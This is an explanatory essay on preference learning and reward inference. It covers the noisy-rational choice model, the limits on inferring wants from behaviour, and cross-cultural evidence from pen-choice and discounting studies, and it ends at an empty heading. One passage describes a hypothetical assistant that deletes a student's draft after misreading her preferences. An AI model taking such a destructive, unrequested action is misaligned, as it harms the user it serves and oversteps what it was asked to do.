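# Cultural variation in the implicit human models used by preference-learning systems

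## What a preference learner assumes about people

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers people's preferences from their behaviour, such as purchases, journeys, moves in a game or ratings of a chatbot's answers. Reward inference produces a reward function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher for outcomes the person values more. The main family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from sequences of actions. Rawat and Rust write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

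Chatbot developers do something similar with comparisons. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Every preference-learning system needs a human model, which is a stated or built-in assumption about how a person's preferences produce the behaviour the system observes. Most use the same model. Engineers have only recently begun to test whether it describes people in general or fits some populations better than others.

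### One journey, several explanations

A driver goes home by the coast road, which takes thirty minutes, instead of the motorway, which takes twenty. The most obvious explanation is that the driver thinks the view is worth the extra ten minutes, but the driver may instead have believed the motorway was jammed, missed the turning, or had a passenger who likes the sea. Each explanation calls for a different suggestion tomorrow. A route planner can infer that the driver likes the view only by assuming, without evidence from the journey, that the driver knew both times, chose for personal enjoyment, and made no mistake.

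*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how a wrong assumption about people can do harm. A graduate student starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant built on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

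### The noisy-rational formula

The standard human model makes room for error with a single number. It gives the probability that a person picks option *a* as

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / [sum of exp(β·R(b)) over all the options b]

or, for short, P(a) proportional to exp(β·R(a)). R(a) is the reward the person attaches to the option. The consistency parameter β fixes how closely choices follow rewards: at zero the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly every choice. Researchers call such a person noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes the formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

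Suppose a driver has three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β at 1, the exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the driver takes the best route on 67 per cent of days. The table gives the other shares, and its last row is used below.

| β | Rewards | Best route | Middle route | Worst route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
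| 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

With only two options the formula shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, a course on RLHF, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. Writing r for the score, and leaving β at 1,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

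An answer that scores 1.5 should therefore beat one that scores 0.5 in 73 per cent of comparisons. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same figure. Training works in reverse, inferring the gap from the choices of annotators, the people who compare the answers. If they prefer answer A over answer B in 73 cases out of 100, the fitted gap is about 1. If they prefer it in 90, the gap is 2.2, and if they split evenly, it is zero. The strength of the preference a reward model learns therefore directly reflects how consistently annotators chose one answer over the other.

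### Three routes to the same formula

One source of the formula is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (2019) explains that the axiom ties the probability of choosing an item from a small set to the probability of choosing it from a larger one. The odds of choosing the coast road over the motorway therefore stay the same whether or not a third road is open. Pitis shows that the formula needs little else. Suppose the odds of A over B depend only on the difference in their value, and rise with it. The odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C, while the differences in value add up. The exponential is the only increasing function that turns sums into products in this way.

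Luce's argument needs at least three options. With two, any increasing function of the gap satisfies the axiom, so the argument does not single out the Bradley–Terry curve for the pairwise comparisons on which most reward models train. The curve is used there in large part because it is convenient. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that its closed form makes the training calculations easy.

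Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption about people. In Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on travel and other discrete choices, people always take the option that is best by their own standards, but those standards include things the researcher cannot see, such as a bad back or a fondness for a certain bridge. McFadden treated the unseen part as a random addition to each option's value. If the additions are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the noisy-rational formula. In 1987, John Rust extended the method to chains of decisions, in which today's choice alters tomorrow's options.

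In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a maximum-entropy method designed to find behaviour that matches the demonstrations on average (for example, in minutes on the road and number of hills) but is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid inferring more than the data support. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that this amounts to modelling people as Boltzmann-rational.

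Pitis takes the agreement of independent derivations as evidence that the formula is important, which seems fair. It is weaker evidence that the formula is true of any particular person, because the derivations differ on what the randomness is. In the economists' version, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the randomness comes entirely from the researcher's inability to observe everything that affects the choice. In the computer scientists' version, it is part of the behaviour itself. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that two methods may generate identical behaviour even though the reward and the noise mean different things in each.

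The disagreement has practical consequences for comparisons between populations. A low β may describe people who choose carelessly or people who choose carefully for reasons that nobody recorded. A designer who selects the relevant features with one society in mind will probably miss more of the reasons that matter in another, which will make people there look inconsistent.

### What has to be true of the chooser

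For the formula to recover what somebody wants, several things must hold at once.

A preference learner assumes that people's choices express what they themselves like. But a guest who leaves the last slice of cake out of courtesy may want it badly. Lambert cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that choice and preference differ and that economists' practice of inferring preference from choice was too simple. A designer can keep the formula by including courtesy in the reward, so that the guest "values" leaving the slice. This predicts what the guest will do at the next dinner party, but it gives the wrong answer when the system later orders cake for the guest alone.

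*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the usual model sets β to 1 for all annotators. Paul Christiano and colleagues, in the 2017 work that brought the method to deep learning, added a constant 10 per cent chance of a random answer. Other researchers have let β vary with the annotator and the question, or with the type of feedback, and found that a good estimate of β improves the learned reward. To estimate it, however, they needed tasks in which they already knew what people were trying to achieve.

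A preference learner assumes that people depart from the best choice only at random. Random errors cancel out over many observations, but systematic ones do not. If a student always underestimates how long work will take, each observation misleads the learner in the same way, and more data only make it more confident in the wrong answer. Hong and colleagues show that how badly a mistaken human model distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of mistake.

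A preference learner assumes that the person sees the options and the situation as the system represents them. Pitis gives an example with eleven equally good chatbot answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. A reader would see two answers and might choose each half the time, but the formula treats them as eleven separate options and gives the paraphrases 91 per cent of the choices. Economists illustrate the same problem with a traveller choosing between a car and a bus, for whom a second bus of another colour adds nothing. Gérard Debreu raised the general objection in 1960. The person and the system can also have different information. In a 2017 experiment, an agent learned behaviour that looked right only from the camera angle its human judges had. People can also understand the task differently. When asked to rate an answer, some think they are being asked for a frank opinion,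 while others think they should be polite.

Finally, a preference learner assumes that it makes sense to pool people's judgments. A reward model that gives each answer a single score treats real differences in taste as noise around one shared preference.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Observed choices are not enough to estimate both β and the overall size of the rewards. In the last row of the table, doubling β and halving every reward leaves each product β·R unchanged, so every choice probability also stays the same. No number of observed journeys could distinguish the two drivers. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games: a highly rational player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a great deal at stake. The paper removes the ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the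 rewards in advance, a size chosen by convention rather than inferred from the players' behavior.

The ambiguity does little harm when the learner models a single person. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a demonstrator is noisier than the learner assumes, the learner recovers a rescaled reward that keeps the options in the same order. The ambiguity matters more when somebody compares people or combines their preferences. Suppose drivers in one town take the motorway in 90 per cent of cases and drivers in another in 73 per cent. With β at 1 for both, the learner infers that the first town's preference is more than twice as strong, with a gap of 2.2 against 1.0. The data fit just as well if both towns have a gap of 2.2 and the second has a β of 0.45. A planner weighing the two towns' interests would reach different decisions depending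 on which account they used.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a "planner", meaning whatever turns wants into actions, including biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

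Three of the resulting explanations fit any behaviour. The driver on the coast road might want nothing and take that road regardless, might want to do whatever he or she happens to do and choose perfectly, or might want to avoid exactly that and choose as badly as possible. Every sensible explanation also has a reversed version that fits the same behaviour, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against that want. Observing the driver on other roads does not help, because each explanation can cover those choices as well.

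Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations, as scientists do when choosing between rival ones, does not rule out the three absurd accounts. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The absurd accounts are among the shortest available, and a mirror image needs only a few more symbols than its original. The sensible account is probably longer, since it has to contain details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price somebody will pay for chocolate, and how strongly for wine. The claim that it is longer is argued rather than proved, and the formal result assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. Neither qualification does much to help someone infer what people want from behaviour alone.

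Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation cannot supply. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational conduct. People evidently have such beliefs, since they constantly interpret one another and often agree, but the beliefs vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by the psychologist Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They remark that any way of dividing conduct into wants and errors carries information about the cultural background of whoever made the division. Culture can therefore affect a system through both the people it observes and the people who decide how it should interpret them.

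The theorem concerns a learner with no assumptions, but every working system makes some. Shah and colleagues tried weak ones: that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the researcher knows the rewards in some of the tasks. With simulated people, learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming a wrong one, but the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed the gain. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also recommends collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards. This is the most practical approach so far, but a calibration carried out in Boston is valid in Nairobi only if people in both cities act on their wants in the same way.

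### Whose psychology

Designers who want a better human model than the formula usually turn to psychology and behavioural economics, but findings from these fields may not hold across populations. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) observed that behavioural scientists routinely make claims about human psychology based on samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Researchers tend to assume that populations vary little, or that these subjects are as representative as any. When Henrich and colleagues compared results from across the behavioural sciences, they found substantial variation between populations.

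Psychology has continued to rely heavily on American samples. *Global minds and local contexts*, an overview of cultural psychology, reports that 68 per cent of the samples in six of the field's most prominent journals came from the United States in the first count, and 67 per cent more than a decade later. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* puts the WEIRD share of samples at 70 to 90 per cent in reviews based on American journals.

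A skewed sample is a reason to doubt that a finding is universal, but it doesn't show that the finding fails elsewhere. Some well-known differences between cultures are under review; *Global minds and local contexts* mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. Two samples can also differ because people understood the experiment differently. That would still be a problem for a preference learner, but a different one from a difference in how people choose. So each part of the human model needs to be tested separately, in more than one population.

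### Different wants, or different ways of acting on them

It is easy to confuse the claim that cultural groups want different things (R differs) with the claim that their wants turn into behaviour differently (β or some other part of the human model differs).

Office workers in one city might order their favourite lunch nine times in ten, while those in a second city order theirs half the time. The second group may care little about lunch, or its members may have equally strong favourites but order what the senior person at the table orders. An engineer might fit a separate reward function for each city to account for the cultural difference. But if people in the second city are deferring to the senior person, their reward function will treat a firm preference as indifference, and a delivery service that relied on it would send them meals at random when they eat alone.

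An engineer can also make the opposite error, which is no better, by attributing every departure from the expected pattern to a low β. The engineer then treats another group's tastes as noise and may "correct" choices that were exactly what people wanted. Telling which error the engineer has made requires evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as a separate report of what people like or a task in which the stakes are known.

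Most of the evidence compares countries, and a country is only a rough proxy for a culture. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn’t Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) includes social norms, daily habits, artistic taste and emotional associations in "culture", and notes that people often belong to more than one culture. Countries also differ in income, schooling, law and available goods, any of which can change people's choices even where culture is the same. Study participants may also be unrepresentative of their own country. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* reports that the psychology students who make up many American samples are younger, more easily influenced and more individualistic than other American adults. Comparing students in California with office workers in Mumbai would mix differences in nationality with differences in age and occupation, and no formula for choice can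 separate them afterwards.

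## Choosing pens in Mumbai and California

In *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) asked students in two countries how much they liked various everyday objects, and only afterwards asked them to pick. This let them measure preference–choice consistency, which is how often people choose the option they have said they like best.

The students attended colleges in northern California and Mumbai. The researchers looked for Indian students whose lives resembled the Americans', and found students who went to prestigious colleges, had college-educated parents and watched MTV and Hollywood films. In a survey, 200 students in Mumbai reported spending about 2,500 rupees a month on nonessentials, roughly 250 dollars after adjusting for prices. Poverty or unfamiliarity with shopping would therefore be unlikely to explain a difference between the two groups.

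### Disjoint and conjoint agency

Savani and colleagues expected a difference because of earlier work on "models of agency", a society's shared ideas and practices about how a good person acts. In the disjoint model, which they consider typical of middle-class North America, a good person acts independently, on their own preferences and goals. In the conjoint model, which they think prevails in India, a good person responds to others' expectations and to the demands of their role and situation, which can mean holding back a preference.

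Most of the evidence for a conjoint model in India came from research on topics other than shopping. In a 1998 study by Miller and Bersoff, Americans felt more responsible for helping people they liked, while Indians felt obliged to help whether or not they liked the person. An ethnographer in the city of Baroda found that middle-class residents said consumption was central to their social lives but denied that it mattered to who they were. The prediction concerns the step from liking something to choosing it, and doesn't imply that Indians lack preferences.

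### Rating first, choosing afterwards

In Study 1, 90 Indian and 88 American students rated 72 pictures of chairs, cups, shirts, watches and similar goods on a scale from 1 to 4, then rated them all again. The researchers predicted that the Americans' ratings would be faster, more stable and more spread out, but none of these predictions held. The Indian students took 1.75 seconds per rating and the Americans 1.65, not a significant difference. The Indians repeated their first rating for 60 per cent of items and the Americans for 63 per cent. The Indian ratings were, if anything, slightly more spread out. These results count against the easiest explanation of the later ones, that the Indian students had no firm preferences to act on.

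The Indian students were slower than the Americans once they had to choose. In Study 2, students picked the item they liked most from sets of four pictures, which took the Indians 4.25 seconds and the Americans 3.79. To check that the Indian students were not simply slow with four pictures at once, the researchers showed shoes to 59 more of them. Those choosing a pair for themselves took 3.8 seconds, and those looking for the only pair without laces took 2.7. This check is weak because spotting missing laces is probably easier for anyone than choosing shoes, and no Americans did the task.

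In Study 3, thirty students from each country rated 64 pictures, then saw them again in 16 sets of four similar items and imagined getting one item from each set. The Americans chose their top-rated item in 73 per cent of trials and the Indians in 63 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent expected by chance. The researchers acknowledge that measurement error could also produce this gap. If a single rating captured the Indian students' liking less accurately, it would predict their choices less well even if they always chose what they liked.

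Study 4 addressed this problem with real goods. The researchers gave 49 American and 60 Indian students five black gel pens to try. The students rated each pen on overall liking, look, design, ink, colour and how it wrote, then picked one to keep without looking back at their ratings. Eighty-four per cent of the Americans took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62 per cent of the Indians.

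Several checks support this result:

- The six answers agreed with one another about equally well in both groups (reliability coefficients of 0.83 and 0.84), so the Indian ratings do not look noisier.
- The single question about overall liking gave nearly the same figures as the average of all six, 86 and 63 per cent.
- The Indian ratings were significantly more spread out than the American ones, so the Indian students were not closer to indifference.
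- Modesty about taking the most valuable pen does not seem to be the reason. The researchers asked 102 more Indian students to guess each pen's price as well as rate it. Liking predicted their choices and guessed price did not, and 67 per cent took their favourite.

The reliability check shows only that a student's six answers agree, which they would also do if the student rated every pen politely. Every existing measure of liking relies on a rating scale or a choice.

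### Losing the choice

The last two studies tested how much people value choosing for themselves. In Study 5, 68 American and 97 Indian students each picked a pen. The experimenter let some of them keep it, but took it back from the others, explaining that it was the last of its kind, and gave them a different one. Most of the replacements were the same models that students in the first group had chosen, so that the two groups rated similar pens. The Americans liked replacement pens much less than chosen ones, while the Indians liked both equally. Because of a clerical error, the Americans answered on a seven-point scale and the Indians on a four-point one, so the researchers had to convert the American scores.

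Study 6 avoided that error and used a gentler method, in which the experimenter handed some students a pen and said he had chosen it for them. The pattern was the same among 59 Americans and 47 Indians.

Preference learners often treat a rating as depending only on the thing rated. This assumption fits the students in Mumbai better than those in California, whose ratings of a pen seem to depend partly on who picked it. People like the California students might rate a film lower when a film service starts it automatically than when they select it themselves. A learner that didn't account for this would infer that they disliked the film.

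Savani and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which working-class European Americans liked pens they had chosen no better than pens an experimenter had chosen for them. The American pattern in Studies 5 and 6 may therefore be more typical of one social class than of Americans in general.

### What a learner would infer from the pens

The noisy-rational formula turns the pen percentages into values of β. Suppose every student likes one pen one unit more than the other four, and likes those four equally. The formula then gives

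share choosing the favourite = exp(β) / [exp(β) + 4]

which rearranges to exp(β) = 4 × share / (1 − share). For the American students this is 4 × 0.84 / 0.16 = 21, and the natural logarithm of 21 is 3.04. The last column of the table shows what a learner would infer about each group if an engineer had set β in California and used it everywhere.

| Students | Chose favourite | exp(β) | β | Liking gap inferred with β fixed at 3.04 |
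|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 84% | 21.0 | 3.04 | 1.00 |
| Indian, Study 4 | 62% | 6.5 | 1.88 | 0.62 |
| Indian, later sample | 67% | 8.1 | 2.09 | 0.69 |

The Indian students' choices in Study 4 fix the product of β and the liking gap at 1.88, so a learner that assumes a β of 3.04 divides one by the other and gets a gap of 0.62. It recovers 62 per cent of a gap that was, by construction, the same size in both countries. (That 62 per cent of these students also chose their favourite is a coincidence.)

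As with the two towns of drivers, the mistake matters most when somebody adds preferences up. Suppose a manufacturer will keep only one of two pens. In California, 100 students prefer the first pen, and in Mumbai, 150 students prefer the second, each by one unit. The learner estimates the total preference at 100 units for the Californians and about 92 for the Mumbai students, so the manufacturer drops the second pen, even though more students prefer it and their preferences are just as strong.

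The calculation simplifies a good deal by assuming that students liked their other four pens equally. If they had, those who passed over their favourite would have chosen evenly among the rest, and their chosen pens would have had an average rank of 3.5 out of 5. The averages that Savani and colleagues report imply a rank of about 2.9 for those Indian students and 2.7 for the Americans, so both groups tended to choose the ones they liked more among the remaining pens. The calculation also treats one unit of liking as the same in both countries. If the wider spread of the Indian ratings means that the Indian students' favourites stood further ahead, their β would be even lower. With a gap of 1.2 units, it would be 1.56.

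Each student also made only one choice, so it is unclear whether β describes individuals. The Indian figure would be the same if just over half the students always took their favourite and the rest picked at random. Because the samples are small, the 95 per cent intervals for β are wide, at roughly 2.3 to 3.8 for the Americans and 1.3 to 2.4 for the Indians in Study 4. The Indian value is fairly certain to be lower, but the size of the difference is much less clear.

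### Noise, or something the ratings missed

The formula treats the Indian students' extra departures from their stated liking as random. But Savani and colleagues suspected in 2008 that the students had reasons, and mentioned one study in which an item's perceived practicality predicted Indians' choices better than Americans', and another in which Indian women chose different clothes after researchers brought up the expectations of friends and family.

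Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015), in *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*, tested one possible reason, that Indians are more inclined to follow social norms. They first checked whether the norms themselves differ. Online participants in both countries read about Rita, a young professional who chooses everyday things either purely by what she likes or by also considering practicality and how others would see her choices. Both groups expected their society to think somewhat better of Rita when she weighed these other considerations (6.0 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale), and the difference was about the same in each country. So any difference in behaviour would have to come from how much weight people give the norm.

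The next three experiments varied how strongly participants felt the norm after they had rated the goods. In Experiment 2, students at Stanford and in Bangalore chose among pictures of household goods and clothes. After each choice, some of them saw drawings of eyes, which psychologists use to give people a faint sense of being watched. In Experiment 3, online participants choosing shoes first typed out a paragraph stating that people in their country either approve or disapprove of those who follow their own preferences. In Experiment 4, participants completed a questionnaire about their values and received a made-up result about how similar they were to their compatriots. People who learn that they are very unlike their compatriots tend to want to fit in, while those who learn that they are very similar tend to want to stand out.

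| Experiment | Condition | Americans choosing a top-rated item | Indians choosing a top-rated item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No eyes | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | Drawings of eyes | 87% | 68% |
| 3 | Society approves of following preferences | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | Society disapproves | 75% | 65% |
| 4 | Motivated to stand out | 76% | 72% |
| 4 | Motivated to fit in | 74% | 65% |

In all three experiments the Indians' consistency changed significantly and the Americans' did not. The evidence from the eyes is weak, because it comes from 112 students and the result for the Indians only just reached significance (p = 0.046). Without the eyes, the difference between the countries was not significant. Experiments 3 and 4 had 506 and 775 participants and gave clearer results.

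These findings are hard to reconcile with what Savani and colleagues reported in 2008. They had tried five times to change Indian students' consistency by making the choice more social. In one attempt a friend watched the student rate and choose, and in another the student chose a pen for a friend sitting alongside. None of the five made a detectable difference, so it is odd that drawn eyes had an effect. One possible explanation is that the friend watched both the rating and the choice and may have influenced both in the same direction, while in 2015 the pressure came only after people had said what they liked. This difference in timing would not obviously explain all five failures, and small samples may have contributed.

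The researchers conclude from Experiment 3 that the extra departures were not random. Indian participants who read that society disapproves of following one's preferences also said afterwards that they had paid less attention to their own likes and dislikes. When the researchers controlled for this, the difference between the countries in how people responded was no longer statistically significant. This support is modest, since people described their attention only after choosing and may have described it to fit their choice.

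Still, the experiments suggest that a fixed β for each country is a poor human model. Using the same arithmetic as for the pens, adjusted for four options, the Bangalore students' β falls from about 2.2 to about 1.8 when the eyes appear. These numbers are rough, partly because the researchers counted a choice as consistent if it matched any of several items tied for the top rating. An engineer who measured β in one setting would mispredict choices in the other. A better model would probably keep β constant and add a term for what other people would approve of, which would count for more when someone feels watched.

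The experiments do not supply that term. In their 2015 study, Savani and colleagues did not ask participants which items they thought others would favour, so it is unknown whether the Indian participants moved towards popular goods, practical ones or something else. They also point out that the pressure may have changed what people liked, in which case their choices matched their new preferences and only their earlier ratings were out of date. A learner would need to distinguish these possibilities to recommend items to the same person in private, whether or not yielding to a norm counts as an error.

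### How far the findings extend

In 2008, Savani and colleagues limited their conclusions to educated, urban, middle-class young people and to everyday purchases. A pen is a trivial good, and people may follow their preferences more closely when more is at stake. They mention contrary evidence from a 1995 survey, in which about half of Indian respondents but only 5 per cent of North Americans said they would marry someone they did not love if that person met all their requirements. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the requirements are preferences too.

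Savani also worked on all of these rating-and-choosing experiments, so a replication by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence than another study from the same group. A related paper, *What Counts as a Choice?* (Savani, Markus and colleagues, 2010), reported five studies in which Americans were more likely than Indians to see their own and other people's actions as choices. If that is right, a log of clicks and purchases contains many actions that the learner treats as choices but the person does not.

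FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to replicate parts of this work. Safin and colleagues succeeded in 2019. Their Indian participants marked fewer choices than the Americans did, with no such difference in a control task, and the averages were nearly identical to the originals. A student replication that Boyce and colleagues reported in 2023 failed. FORRT records the third attempt, part of a much larger project, as mixed.

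That project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), repeated studies behind 28 published psychological findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Reviewers approved the procedures in advance, and each sample completed about half of the studies. Fifteen of the 28 findings replicated at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Klein and colleagues repeated one experiment from the 2010 paper, in which people recalled either personal actions or actions involving others and said whether each had been a choice. In the original, Indians described 61 per cent of personal actions as choices and 71 per cent of actions involving others, while the figures for Americans were almost the same (83 and 82 per cent). In the repeat, 122 Indian students described 63 per cent of each kind as choices, an estimate precise enough to rule out an effect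 of the original size. Across all the university samples, people described 74 per cent of personal actions as choices and 82 per cent of actions involving others, a pattern the original experiment had found only among Indians.

This is a failure for that particular finding, but it does not test the paper's broader claim that Indians see fewer of their actions as choices. The new figures give some support to that claim, since 63 per cent is below both averages for the whole sample, though Klein and colleagues did not set out to make that comparison. They also did not test whether people choose the things they like best.

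*Many Labs 2* is relevant to the pen choices mainly for its more general conclusion. Klein and colleagues reported little difference in effect sizes between samples from more and less WEIRD societies. The size of an effect depended heavily on which finding was being tested and hardly at all on the sample. If that held for psychology in general, an engineer would have some reason to use the same human model everywhere.

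Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* that the comparison could not have shown much either way. The group, which includes Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, who introduced the term WEIRD, objects to how Klein and colleagues turned the term's five letters into a scale and split countries into two groups at the average. The split put the American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, among the less rich samples, and grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden but not with Uruguay. Klein and colleagues also assigned each participant the culture of the country where the study took place, although about 16 per cent had been born elsewhere, and had not chosen the findings or the sites with cultural differences in mind.

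The samples may be the larger problem. They came mostly from universities and online panels, and 39 per cent of the participants were in the United States. Using a measure of cultural distance built from the World Values Survey, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues calculated that the average participant's country was closer to the United States (0.062) than Germany is (0.069). They then simulated studies with the same mix of countries and a typical effect size. Comparing WEIRD and less WEIRD samples detected a cultural difference only 28 per cent of the time when the effect was absent in the most distant cultures, and 4 per cent of the time when it was half as large there.

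Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also reanalysed the original data with their own measure of distance. The effects of culture were slightly larger, but the conclusions did not change substantially. They attribute this to the same lack of statistical power. That explanation is plausible, but it means their reanalysis cannot show that culture matters either. An engineer therefore cannot tell from *Many Labs 2* or the criticism of it whether β varies across countries.

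## Risk and delay across many countries

Economists have measured attitudes to risk and delay in dozens of countries, so the international evidence on these parts of the human model is unusually good. Researchers have gone beyond the plain noisy-rational formula by building reward learners that allow for short-sightedness, risk aversion or mistaken beliefs about the task. Anyone who builds in such a bias has to choose its form and its strength, and a form that fits every country might still need a different strength in each.

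### Writing impatience into the formula

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. In the textbook version, each period of waiting multiplies the value by the same discount factor, γ. With γ at 0.9 a year, 100 euros are worth 90 if they come next year and 81 if they come the year after. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind merely because time has passed.

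Real people sometimes do. Shah and colleagues give the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically prefer the $110, but when the thirty days are up and the choice is between today and tomorrow, some of them take the $100. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is the present value of an amount A that arrives after D days, and k is the discount rate. With k at 0.2, $110 in 31 days is worth $15.28 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $14.29, so the person plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, the $110 is worth $91.67 and the $100 is available immediately, so the person takes the $100.

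Engineers can add other biases in the same way. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents loss aversion by shrinking large rewards with a logarithm and multiplying losses by a constant, c. When c is 2, a loss of 10 counts twice as much as a gain of 10.

### The same anomalies in 61 countries

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between hypothetical sums of money now and later, scaled to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. For those who took the $500, the later sum rose to $600 and, if they still refused to wait, to $750. For those who chose to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. The researchers repeated the questions with payments instead of gains, and with sums ten times as large.

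Further questions tested for five anomalies, patterns that a constant discount rate cannot explain. Someone with present bias, for example, prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. Someone with gain–loss asymmetry discounts gains more steeply than losses. They would also rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but they would rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year.

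All five anomalies appeared in every country, and differences between countries explained only 2 to 8 per cent of the variation in who showed them. *How time preferences differ* (Wang, Rieger and Hens, 2016) had found the hyperbolic pattern in all 53 countries surveyed. So an engineer has good grounds for modelling the same kinds of discounting bias everywhere.

Forty-six per cent of participants showed none of the five biases, although a short questionnaire probably misses the weaker cases. Gain–loss asymmetry was the most common, but 40 per cent of participants showed it, so a learner that assumed it in every user would be wrong about most of them. Only 11 per cent showed subadditivity, which means discounting more steeply over two separate years than over the same two years taken together.

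### How much the strength varies

Ruggeri and colleagues also scored each participant from 0 (always chose the patient option) to 19 (never chose it). National averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries explained at most 20 per cent of the variation in scores, but countries at the extremes can still differ widely. If scores follow a bell curve, a random Argentine participant would be less patient than a random Japanese one about 92 per cent of the time.

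*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger survey that also covers risk, with 80,000 people in 76 countries and a representative sample in each. To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose five times between a hypothetical sum today and a larger one in a year, raising the later sum after an impatient answer and lowering it after a patient one. To measure risk taking, they asked for five choices between an even chance of a prize and a sure payment, adjusting the sure payment based on earlier answers. People also rated their own patience and willingness to take risks.

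The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East. When Falk and colleagues compared every pair of countries, 83 per cent of the differences in patience and 78 per cent of those in risk taking were statistically significant. Yet nationality explained only 13.5 per cent of the variation between individuals in patience and 9 per cent in risk taking. Both results can hold because samples of a thousand people are large enough to detect even small differences between averages.

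Country explains 13.5 per cent of the variance in individual patience, so predicting a user's patience from the national average reduces the typical error by only about 7 per cent (√(1 − 0.135) ≈ 0.93). A learner that observes one person for long enough should therefore estimate that person's own discount rate. National differences matter more when a system pools many people, because individual differences then average out and national ones do not. Average patience is 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia and 0.21 below it in South America, so a learner that used one discount rate for both regions would be wrong about at least one of them.

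The national share may also be an underestimate. Falk and colleagues note that some of the variation within countries could be measurement error. If error made up 40 per cent of all the variation in patience, for instance, nationality would explain 22.5 per cent of what remained.

Age and sex are only a partial substitute for nationality. Women were less willing than men to take risks in almost every country. But the way patience changes with age appears to depend on how developed the country is, so an age adjustment estimated in Germany might be wrong in Ghana.

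### From a ranking to a parameter

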